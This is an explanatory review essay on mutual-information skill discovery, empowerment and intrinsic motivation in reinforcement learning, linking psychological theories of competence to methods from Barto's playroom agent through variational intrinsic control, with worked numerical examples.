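# Mutual-information skill discovery and competence motivation in machines

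## Competence motivation, reward learning and mutual information

Mutual-information skill discovery is a family of methods for training artificial agents without giving them a task. The agent has a set of labels and acts under one of them for a period of time. It earns reward when an observer who sees only what happened in the world could work out which label the agent was using. Nobody specifies how the agent should behave under each label. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) compares such rewards with the human need to feel competent, and notes that agents with simulated bodies have learned to run, hop and flip under them.

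The comparison between machine learning of skills and competence motivation predates mutual-information skill discovery. In 2004, Barto, Singh and Chentanez proposed in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that machines should build up a repertoire of abilities before anyone gives them a problem, and they pointed to the "drive for mastery" that psychologists had been discussing for half a century. If designers reward an agent only for having distinguishable effects, have they given it a motive for mastery? The answer depends partly on what psychologists meant by such a motive and partly on what the reward measures.

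### Why hunger could not explain play

According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), Sigmund Freud's theory of instincts and Clark Hull's theory of drive reduction dominated the study of motivation in the 1950s. Of the two, experimenters worked with Hull's. He traced behaviour to four bodily needs, which Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, list as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces a drive, which makes the animal act, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely to happen again. Objects and events that regularly accompany drive reduction gain some reinforcing power themselves, which Hull called secondary reinforcement, but they lose it unless the pairing recurs from time to time.

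Theorists could explain a great deal of behavior with secondary reinforcement, but they had trouble explaining why animals did things they had no evident need to do. Nissen reported in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze, although the shock raised their arousal and they had never found food there. Butler showed in 1953 that rhesus monkeys would learn to tell stimuli apart when the only reward was a look at their surroundings. Montgomery found that well-fed, rested rats preferred exploring a maze to returning to their nest. Harry Harlow, who coined the term "intrinsic motivation" in 1950, watched monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward.

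Ryan and his co-authors review the drive theorists' replies. One was that novelty might provoke anxiety, which exploring relieves. But animals would then be expected to avoid novel places, and Montgomery found that frightening them generally made them explore less. Another was that exploration could have become a secondary reinforcer by often leading to food. But animals explore soon after birth, before much pairing can have occurred, and the urge to explore resists extinction in a way that secondary reinforcers do not. The remaining reply was to add more drives, and several people proposed drives for exploration, visual exploration, manipulation and avoiding boredom.

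Robert White criticized this last reply in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), his most famous contribution according to the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White*. He argued that the additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Barto (2012) sets out the reasons in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike hunger, curiosity doesn't start from a deficit in the tissues, and exploration tapers off rather than ending in a definite act of consumption. An animal that looks for novelty is also raising its supposed exploratory drive, which on Hull's principle should not reinforce anything. If reducing a drive is what reinforces behavior, boredom should be the reward for exploring, but few people find boredom rewarding.

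The dispute was not about whether exploring helps an animal to survive, since everybody accepted that it can. As Barto explains, the disagreement was over where the pull comes from: whether exploration attracts an animal because exploring predicted a meal earlier in its own life, or because evolution built the attraction in. White and his allies took the second view. (A designer who writes a reward for exploring into an agent stands roughly where evolution stands in that account, so the machine case begins with White's side of the argument already granted.)

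White proposed to treat exploration, manipulation and sheer activity as expressions of a single motive to have effects on one's surroundings, which he called *effectance*. He called the satisfaction of having an effect a feeling of efficacy, and the capacity to interact effectively with one's surroundings *competence*. Effectance occupies "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", when the animal is neither hungry nor in danger. White did not dispute Hull's account of hunger, but he thought that hunger and similar drives left too much unexplained, above all how people and the higher mammals come to cope with the world. They cannot do it at birth, and White denied that simply growing up would enable them to. He thought they also had to keep practising, and that effectance motivated them to do so.

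This motive does not require success. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on why people enjoy video games, stresses that for White the satisfaction in exploratory play comes from seeing the effects one produces by acting on the world, whether or not one was aiming at them. But the effects have to stay interesting. Borrowing a phrase from Donald Hebb, White held that interest depends on "difference-in-sameness", something new within something familiar, and that it subsides once a situation "no longer presents new possibilities". A toddler who discovers a light switch, for example, will flick it thirty times and then leave it alone. Without this need for novelty, as Deterding and colleagues observe, White's theory would predict that people would keep popping bubble wrap forever.

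Susan Harter, a developmental psychologist, reworked the model for children in 1978. She wanted it to explain failure as well as success, and how other people reward a child's efforts until the child learns to do so alone. She also tied pleasure to challenge. When she gave sixth-graders anagrams of three to six letters, their pleasure increased with perceived difficulty only up to a point. Later evidence has been more mixed than the idea's popularity suggests. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi report in *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities* that studies of a wider range of activities did not consistently support this link, although they found that perceived challenge strongly predicted enjoyment in internet chess.

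Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats competence as one of three innate psychological needs, alongside autonomy and relatedness. A need in their sense is something a person must have to flourish, whether or not the person is pursuing it. Children, according to *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, do not play in order to feel competent. The video-game paper identifies a tension in the theory. If doing well satisfies people, they should choose tasks at which they are certain to succeed, but the theory says they seek tasks at which they will improve and sometimes fail. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) go further and distinguish several facets within the theory's own definitions of competence, including White's effectance.

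### States, actions and where reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. In the standard picture, at each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. A component called the critic then scores what has just happened with a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its return, the total reward it can expect from now on.

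Most systems give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further off counts about a third as much. Because the agent tries to maximize this sum, it may do best to give up reward now to reach a state from which it can collect more later. To do this it has to control which state its environment enters next, which is one reason engineers say such an agent acquires skill, even at a task as narrow as backgammon.

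Mathematically, the reward can be any bounded function of the state, or of the state and action. An engineer gives a backgammon program 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then writes a different reward function for the next problem. Barto and colleagues thought this wasteful, since an animal uses one motivational system for all its problems. They also pointed out that an animal's critic, the part that produces the reward signal, is inside its head. A pat or a word of praise becomes a reward only when the brain registers it and produces a signal, so in that sense all reward is intrinsic.

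For machines, it is more useful to define an *intrinsic reward* as one computed from the agent's own experience and not from success at a task set from outside. The learning procedure is the same for both kinds of reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber made this point about artificial curiosity in 1991, and Barto treats it as the basis of the whole approach. In Barto's account, a designer gives an agent something like curiosity by changing only the function that generates the reward.

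Barto argues that it makes sense to call a learning machine motivated. He also cites McFarland and Bösser, who argued that motivational language explains nothing unless the agent weighs alternatives before it acts. A clockwork figure, for example, has many internal states, but describing them as motives doesn't help explain its behavior. An agent that estimates the return from several actions and chooses among them seems to meet this condition, at least in a minimal sense. What it is motivated to do then depends on its reward function, and reward functions inspired by the same psychology can differ considerably.

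One that comes close to White is Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, or RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel published in 2020. Lintunen and colleagues use it to formalise effectance. The agent learns a summary φ(s) of each state s that leaves out whatever it cannot influence. When it moves from state s to state s′, its reward is

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′),

where the top line is the size of the change in the summary and N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new state. The agent therefore gets nothing for changes beyond its control, and less and less for changes it has already seen. The same change earns half as much on the fourth visit as on the first, and a tenth as much on the hundredth. Here the fading of interest is written into the denominator.

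RIDE scores single steps, while mutual-information methods score whole patterns of behaviour, which they represent as *skills*. A skill is a policy conditioned on a label z that is held fixed for a stretch of time. The agent draws its action a from π(a | s, z), so in the same state s it may act differently when z = 1 than when z = 2. The label can be an index number with no meaning of its own. The older term *option* refers to a policy with a rule for when to stop. Barto and colleagues compare an option to a subroutine but caution that it is not a fixed sequence of movements. This also applies to skills, since the agent keeps responding to the state while a skill runs.

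Skills are useful in practice because an agent can reuse them. Someone who can already open doors does not have to relearn the wrist motion for every building. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), finds that well-chosen skills help an agent explore, work out which of its decisions led to a result, and apply what it has learned in new situations. The survey also warns that a badly matched set of skills can slow learning, and that finding skills takes computation and experience, which must be offset by savings on later tasks. Barto similarly reads White as saying that a competent creature has a broad stock of reusable skills for controlling its surroundings, acquired before it needs them for any particular problem.

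### Entropy, mutual information and two lamps

A designer who wants an agent to build such a stock needs a score that goes up as the stock improves and that refers to no task. Mutual information is a candidate. It is defined through entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a variable Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

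with the sum running over all the values. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. A certainty has entropy 0, two equally likely possibilities have ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and n equally likely possibilities have ln n. Raising e to the entropy turns it back into a count, since e^0.693 is 2.

The mutual information between Z and some other variable S is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Z:

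I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

The last term is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after observing S. In skill discovery, Z is the skill label and S is what the skill brings about.

Suppose an agent has two skills and the room has two lamps. The agent picks a skill by tossing a fair coin. Skill 1 lights lamp 1 nine times out of ten and lamp 2 the other time, and skill 2 does the reverse. An observer who sees only the lamps has to say which skill the agent used. Before any lamp comes on, the observer's uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Now lamp 1 lights up. The skills were equally likely and equally reliable, so the probability that the agent used skill 1 is 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

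−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats.

Lamp 2 would have left the same uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, and e^0.368 is about 1.4. The agent has two skills, but its control over the room is equivalent to only about 1.4 perfectly distinguishable outcomes. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information, since perfect reliability would leave no uncertainty and give 0.693 nats, or 2 outcomes.

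The same calculation gives the figures below for other cases. In each case, every skill has its own lamp and the agent uses all skills equally often. With four skills, misses are spread evenly across the three wrong lamps.

| Skills | Skill lights its own lamp | Mutual information (nats) | Equivalent distinguishable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the time | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.082 | 1.1 |
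| 2 | 90% | 0.368 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.693 | 2 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.951 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.386 | 4 |

Going down the two-skill rows, the score rises with reliability. It rises with variety as well, and four skills that sometimes miss beat two that never do. An equivalent way of writing mutual information makes the two ingredients explicit:

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

The first term is the variety of what happens in the room, and the second is how unpredictable the result remains once the skill is known. An agent that lights lamp 1 whatever its label has no variety and scores zero. An agent whose lamps come on at random has the maximum variety, 0.693 nats, but its second term is also 0.693 nats, so it scores zero too. To score well, an agent must be able to produce different results and produce each one reliably. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by competence, which explains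 the measure's appeal. Empowerment, an older idea from the study of artificial agents, is the highest value such a quantity could reach from a given state.

An agent learns from single trials, so a designer has to turn this average into a reward for each trial. One reward that works is the logarithm of the observer's new probability for the true skill divided by its old one. When the right lamp comes on, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. When the wrong lamp comes on, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the reward is −1.609. The right lamp comes on nine times out of ten, so the average reward is 0.368, which equals the mutual information. The skill-discovery rewards that Lintunen and colleagues reproduce have this form, but a learned model called a *discriminator* replaces the observer. If the agent always draws its skills with equal probability, the 0.5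 is a constant and the designer can drop it without changing which behaviour is best.

The lamp score resembles White's feeling of efficacy in that neither depends on hitting a particular target. If the lamps are swapped, so that skill 1 always lights lamp 2 and skill 2 always lights lamp 1, the mutual information is still 0.693 nats. The score matches the everyday sense of competence, being good at what one set out to do, less well, because the agent's only objective is to make its skills identifiable.

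The two differ on boredom. Once both skills work perfectly, every trial earns the same reward, ln(1/0.5) = 0.693, because the formula has no counterpart to RIDE's denominator. This is also the maximum for an agent with two equally likely labels, since mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the label. While the agent's skills are unreliable, the reward does push it to improve, and an onlooker might well call this practice. Once they are reliable, a third lamp in the room would add nothing to its reward unless someone gave it a third label.

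## The first machine models of competence and control, 2004 to 2014

In 2004 Barto and colleagues built a system in which an agent was meant to practise a skill, get bored once the skill had become routine, and move on to another. A year later Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings from its current state. Empowerment does not measure whether the agent is getting better at anything. Research on improvement and research on control therefore began separately, and mutual-information skill discovery later took most of its mathematics from the research on control.

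### A playroom with a light switch and a toy monkey

Barto and colleagues tested their idea in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that started music when pressed and one that stopped it. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker that it could place in the room. It could flick the switch only with both its eye and hand on it, and it could tell the blocks apart only when the light was on. The monkey cried out if the bell rang while music was playing in the dark. Making this happen from scratch took 14 actions, because the agent had to turn on the light to find the music block, turn the light off again, and then kick the ball into the bell.

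The designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound were *salient*, meaning worth noticing. The first time the agent happened to cause such an event, the program created a new option for it, along with an option model, which is a learned prediction of where that option leads from each state. The reward depended on how badly this model had predicted the event. Lintunen and colleagues write it, for a step from state s to state s′, as

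r ∝ 1 − P(s′ | s) if s′ is salient, and 0 otherwise.

Here P is roughly the model's probability that the option would lead from s straight to s′. (It is not quite a probability, since the model gives less weight to events that it expects only after several steps.)

Suppose the agent turns on the light by chance. Its model for the light is almost empty, so P is near 0 and the reward is near 1. The agent learns that turning on the light brings reward, so it does it again. With each repetition it gets better at turning on the light, and its model gets better at predicting that the light will come on. The reward falls to 0.1 when P reaches 0.9, and to 0 when P reaches 1. The reward fades here because the agent learns, whereas in RIDE, the effectance reward described earlier, it fades because of a visit counter. If the agent later turns on the light from an unfamiliar state, the prediction fails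 and some of the reward comes back.

In the simulation, the agent learned to control the light first, and learned to make the monkey cry out last. It kept flicking the switch long after this had stopped bringing it reward, because it needed the light for the harder events. It learned to produce those fairly quickly once it had the easier skills. Barto and colleagues also ran a test in which they gave an external reward whenever the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 runs, an agent with both intrinsic and external rewards learned this task much faster than one with only the external reward.

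This was a small demonstration, and the designers picked the salient events by hand. They acknowledged that surprise at such events could not explain why many kinds of exploration are interesting. Lintunen and colleagues add that the agent's repertoire grows because the program creates an option at every new salient event, not because the agent is rewarded for having more skills.

### From surprise to progress

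An agent rewarded for bad predictions can get stuck on things that never become predictable. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagine a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The way it bounces depends on details it cannot perceive, so its predictions stay poor and it keeps running into the wall. They group the playroom agent with this robot. The playroom agent's short list of salient events probably protected it from most such traps, but a bell that rang at random would presumably have kept rewarding it.

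Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the fall in error and not the error itself. The agent predicts what will happen, sees what does happen, learns from it, and then predicts the same situation again:

r = E(before learning) − E(after learning).

He tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four possible actions, and it sped up learning even when parts of the grid were pure noise. Oudeyer and colleagues doubted that it would work on a robot. A comparison across a single learning step is easily distorted by chance. It also fails for a learner that memorises each example immediately, because its error drops to zero every time, whether or not there was anything to learn.

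Comparing errors over a longer period creates another problem. Suppose a robot watches a leaf blowing in the wind, which it predicts with an average error of 0.5, and then turns to a white wall, which it predicts perfectly. Its error has dropped by 0.5 and it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had their robot sort its experience into regions of similar situations and compare errors only within a region. The reward in region R is

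r = ⟨E_R(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over recent predictions and θ is how far back the comparison goes. They called this quantity *learning progress*. They typically averaged over about 25 predictions and compared averages 15 predictions apart. The error for the leaf stays at 0.5 and the error for the wall stays at 0, so neither pays. A rattle that the robot predicts with an error of 0.6, and some time later with an error of 0.4, pays 0.2.

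The robot starts with a single region and splits it in two when it contains too many examples, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each side as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of past errors. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected progress. Oudeyer and colleagues put a real robot on a baby's play mat among objects it could learn to manipulate. It spent its time first on what was easy to learn and then on harder things, an order nobody had programmed, and it avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

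But this is progress in prediction, and an astronomer can predict an eclipse without being able to cause one. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, point out that the two abilities may be only loosely connected, and they give a version of the reward for skills. The agent sets itself a goal g, tries to reach it for a limited time, and measures the distance d(g) by which it missed. Its reward is proportional to the improvement since its last attempt at the same goal:

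r = C · (d_last time(g) − d_this time(g)),

with C a constant. An agent that misses a cube by 10 cm, then by 6, 5 and 5 again, earns 4, 1 and 0 if C is 1. It would earn nothing from a goal that it can always reach, or from one so hard that its attempts never get closer. Oudeyer and Kaplan connected this with *flow*, Csikszentmihalyi's word for absorption in a task that is neither too easy nor too difficult. They also remarked that hardly anyone had tried such rewards on machines. Andrew Stout and Barto took up the idea in 2010 under the name *competence progress*, and used it to choose which of several skills an agent should practise next.

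Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Santucci and colleagues compared several signals for choosing which skill to train. According to Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, the best signals measured improvement in the skill itself, while prediction errors and improvements in prediction did worse. This was one comparison on one set of tasks, but later systems also used changes in skill to choose what to train. In CURIOUS, a 2019 system in which a simulated robot arm learned to move cubes, the agent mostly chose the kind of goal on which its success rate was changing fastest. Lintunen and colleagues explain that it counted falls as well as rises, so it returned to skills it was forgetting.

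### Empowerment on an open grid

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers have to write a new utility function for every system and task, and asked how nature avoids this. Death gives an animal too little feedback, too late, to teach it which situations are good. *Empowerment*, their companion paper from the same year, gives the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and money in a bank account, each of which gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a player with more available moves is usually better off. The argument draws on information theory and on James Gibson's view that animals perceive the world in terms of what they can do in it. It does not draw on White's concept of effectance or on reinforcement learning.

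Simply counting an agent's actions would not work, because many of them may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, and receives whatever its sensors show after the last one. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information that can get through it, however the sender chooses its signals. Empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

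𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the sequence of actions, p(a) is the probability with which the agent uses each sequence, and S′ is what it senses n steps later, starting from state s. Mutual information normally depends on how often the agent does each thing. Taking the maximum over p(a) removes that dependence, and what remains is a property of the agent's situation. The definition has lasted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) still starts from it, although there the agent may look at the state between actions.

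When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on a large, walled square grid can see its own position. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it was. Over two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 possible action sequences. In the middle of the grid these lead to only 13 different cells, because some sequences end in the same place, so its empowerment there is ln 13 = 2.56 nats. In a corner the walls block many of its moves, so it can reach only 6 cells and its empowerment is ln 6 = 1.79 nats.

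| Position of the agent | Cells it can be in after two steps | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 6 | 1.79 |
| One cell along the wall from the corner | 8 | 2.08 |
| One cell from both walls | 11 | 2.40 |
| One cell from one wall, two from the other | 12 | 2.48 |
| At least two cells from every wall | 13 | 2.56 |

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment goes down this table row by row and reaches open space after four moves. It then has no reason to move further, because no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment. It also never has to visit the 13 cells. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) emphasise in *Empowerment*, a review of the first eight years of this research, that the agent calculates how it could affect the world without having to carry out any of those actions.

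Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated an agent's empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gave an empowerment of 4.11 nats. If the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 5.40 nats, equivalent to about 221 outcomes, because the same final cell counted separately for each position of the box. An immovable box got in the way and reduced the number of reachable cells to as few as 58. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference, because empowerment counts only the control that an agent can perceive.

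They also tried a maze of ten cells by ten. Cells with high empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the agent looked only a few steps ahead. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how general this is, and that it cannot hold everywhere, because the world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon. Looking further ahead does not always help. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so all cells would have the same empowerment, ln 100, and empowerment could no longer be used to tell good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

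Klyubin and colleagues summed up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They noted in passing that if a predator eats the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect from then on, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid being eaten without any instruction to survive, provided the danger lies within its horizon. Salge and colleagues describe this as a natural drive to avoid death. They also report simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which several such agents shared a world. In some of these worlds, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

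### What a motive is for and what it measures

By 2007 there were enough of these rewards for Oudeyer and Kaplan to publish a typology, which they restated the following year. It distinguishes *knowledge-based* motivation, in which the agent compares what happened with what it expected, from *competence-based* motivation, in which the agent compares what happened with a goal it had set itself. A small "morphological" class covers rewards that depend only on how current sensor readings relate to each other. Learning progress is knowledge-based and competence progress is competence-based. Oudeyer and Kaplan also class the playroom reward as knowledge-based, although its designers wanted a "drive for mastery", because the agent computes it from a prediction error.

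They put empowerment in the knowledge-based class too, with rewards for rare events and for gaining information. Empowerment fits that class poorly, though the choice is understandable because calculating it requires a model of what follows from each action. Marco Mirolli and Baldassarre later described knowledge-based systems as using measures "related to the capacity of the system to model its environment" (quoted in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*). Empowerment instead measures what the agent could do in its environment, so an agent locked in a prison cell has low empowerment even if it models the cell perfectly. Empowerment does not quite belong in the competence-based class either, because the agent sets no goals and never checks whether it has reached one.

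In 2013, Mirolli and Baldassarre distinguished the *function* of a motive, which is what it is for, from its *mechanism*, which is what the agent computes it from. The playroom reward has a knowledge-based mechanism, but its function is to build skills. On this view, Santucci and colleagues compared how well different mechanisms serve that function, and a mechanism that measured skill directly did best.

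Salge and colleagues say that the function of empowerment is preparedness. They give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. A preference for having options spares people from working out how the corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives. Because this function doesn't involve learning, Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Where an agent has high empowerment but knows little about its environment, a curious agent would explore, while an empowerment-seeking agent would stay. They also warn designers not to rely on empowerment for a task whose goal lies somewhere with few options, because the agent will not go there.

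In principle, an agent could still become more capable under this measure by moving to a better place or, as Klyubin and colleagues mention, by changing its own sensors and actuators. They explored the second option with simulated evolution, in which a program varied the layout of an agent's sensors and kept the layouts that gave higher empowerment, so the improvement happened over generations rather than through an individual's practice. The same selection would remove the eyes of a creature that lives in total darkness, if eyes took any resources to maintain, but would keep them if the creature could produce a flash of light.

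### Finding the maximum when outcomes are uncertain

Counting cells works only if each action has one certain result. Otherwise the agent has to find the probabilities p(a) that give the most information, and researchers generally used a procedure that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut had each published in 1972. It begins by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then calculates how distinctive the results are:

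d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) ln [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all outcomes s′, and p(s′) is the probability of that outcome averaged over everything the agent might do. It multiplies the probability of each sequence by e^d(a), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and repeats. Sequences with distinctive results gain probability and the others lose it. The estimate of empowerment at each round is the average of d(a), and the procedure stops when this barely changes.

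Suppose an agent has three buttons and two lamps. Button 1 always lights lamp 1, button 2 always lights lamp 2, and button 3 lights one of them at random. Each button starts with probability 1/3. Buttons 1 and 2 each have d = ln 2 = 0.693, and button 3 has d = 0 because its results match the average, so the first estimate is 0.462 nats. Multiplying each probability by e^d doubles the weight of the two reliable buttons. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the estimate rises to 0.555. The next round gives 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111, with an estimate of 0.616. Eventually the random button's probability approaches zero and the estimate settles at 0.693 nats, or ln 2, because the three buttons give the agent only two distinguishable outcomes.

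The difficulty is the number of sequences. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps, and the procedure has to consider all of them for every state the agent evaluates. If the sensor readings are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that the agent can only approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged that this required too much computation for a robot to do while it was running. By 2013, Salge and colleagues could name only one use on a real robot, a proof of principle on Sony's robot dog AIBO.

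In 2011, Tom Anthony and colleagues reduced the computation needed to calculate empowerment with a method they called impoverished empowerment. The agent looks a few steps ahead, keeps only the handful of action sequences that add most to its empowerment, and looks ahead again from where each of those ends. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes these sequences as "meta-actions" from which the agent builds longer ones. They resemble skills in that the agent keeps them because they lead to different places. But the agent cannot adjust a sequence while carrying it out, and to find the sequences it must already know the probability of every outcome of every action.

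## Variational intrinsic control, 2015 to 2016

Impoverished empowerment required known probabilities and fixed sequences of actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind removed these two restrictions one at a time. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience, though still for action sequences fixed in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced the sequences with options, which respond to what happens along the way. Most later skill-discovery methods started from the reward in this paper.

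### Guessing actions from their results

Researchers had generally calculated empowerment forwards, from each action sequence to its possible results. Mohamed and Rezende worked backwards, from the result to the sequence that produced it. Mutual information has the same value in both directions, so they could write it as

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s),

where A is the action sequence, s is the starting state and S′ is the state in which the sequence ends. The forward calculation needs the probability of every result. The backward calculation needs only a guess about what the agent did, and a network can learn to make that guess from experience, because the agent has a record of its own actions.

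If q(a | s, s′) is the probability that the network gives to sequence a, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ln q(A | s, S′)],

where E stands for the average over many trials. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true mutual information. David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived it about a decade earlier. It holds because no set of guesses can have a higher average logarithm than the true probabilities. A bad guesser can therefore only make the agent's control look smaller than it is.

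In the two-lamp example, skills that light the right lamp 90% of the time give a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If the observer is only 70% sure of its answer, the bound is 0.693 + 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = 0.252 nats. If it is overconfident, at 99% sure, the bound is 0.224 nats. Raising the bound therefore improves the observer's guesses as well as the agent's skills.

A second network learns which sequences the agent should consider. For given guesses, the best probability of a sequence is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the average of ln q over the results of that sequence and β controls how strongly the agent favours recognisable sequences. The estimate of empowerment is

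(1/β) ln Σ e^(βu),

with the sum running over all sequences. The network learns to output this number directly, so nobody has to add up the terms.

In the middle of the open grid described earlier, 5 of the 25 two-step sequences return the agent to its starting cell. If it ends there, the best guess about which sequence it took gives each of those five a probability of 1/5. With β = 1, they contribute 5 × 1/5 = 1 to the sum. Every other reachable cell also contributes 1, so the sum is 13 and the empowerment is ln 13 = 2.56 nats, the same value as counting gives. An agent that chose uniformly at random among the 25 sequences would finish where it started one time in five. With the best probabilities for choosing sequences, it finishes in each of the 13 cells equally often, which is why Mohamed and Rezende also describe this distribution as an efficient way to explore.

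They tested five-step sequences in grid worlds with up to 400 states and gave the networks only 20 × 20 images. In a grid with two rooms, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values. They then tested worlds too large for the exact calculation. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and stayed behind it. In another world, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened.

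Mohamed and Rezende's paper was published at NeurIPS, where a reviewer summed up the experiments as "we tried it on some toy problems and it seemed to work ok". They replied that they had compared their method with the exact solution, as all earlier work had done. That comparison covered only small grids, and the method has not worked well on larger problems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran it on a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena, where an agent seeking empowerment should move away from the walls. Training was unstable, and the robot mostly stayed where it was.

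The method also estimated empowerment as if the agent would commit to five actions and carry them out blindly. In practice, the agent took one action, looked at the result and estimated empowerment again before choosing the next.

### An objective for options

Gregor and colleagues removed this assumption by having the agent choose an option instead of a sequence of actions. The agent draws the option's label z from the skill prior p(z | s₀), then follows the policy π(a | s, z) until it takes a special action that ends the option in a final state s_f. Two options that reliably lead to the same final state count as one, even if they take different routes.

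The objective is the mutual information between the label and the final state, given the starting state:

I(Z; S_f | s₀) = H(S_f | s₀) − H(S_f | Z, s₀)
= H(Z | s₀) − H(Z | S_f, s₀).

These are the same two forms as for the lamps, and they are equal because of Bayes' rule, by which

p(s_f | z, s₀) / p(s_f | s₀) = p(z | s_f, s₀) / p(z | s₀).

Taking the logarithm of either side and averaging gives the mutual information.

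The first line is hard to use, since p(s_f | s₀) is the chance of reaching a state averaged over every option the agent might have chosen. The second line replaces this with an inference about the agent's own choice. A discriminator q can learn that inference, and the lower bound becomes

I(Z; S_f | s₀) ≥ E[ln q(z | s₀, s_f) − ln p(z | s₀)].

The quantity inside the brackets, r = ln q − ln p, is the reward for a single trial. Gregor and colleagues also explain it by counting options. Roughly, 1/p is the number of options the agent had to choose from, and 1/q is the number that could have produced this final state. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of groups of options that do different things, and the reward is the logarithm of that number.

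"Variational Intrinsic Control" illustrates the role of the prior with three options. Option 1 always leads to state 1, and options 2 and 3 always lead to state 2, so the agent can reach only two distinct states. If it chooses all three options equally often, it ends in state 2 two-thirds of the time, which is less varied than an even split between the states. The table gives the resulting rewards with a perfect discriminator.

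| Option | Final state | Reward if the agent chooses each option 1/3 of the time | Reward if it chooses them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 1 | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| 2 | State 2 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| 3 | State 2 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| Average | | 0.637 | 0.693 |

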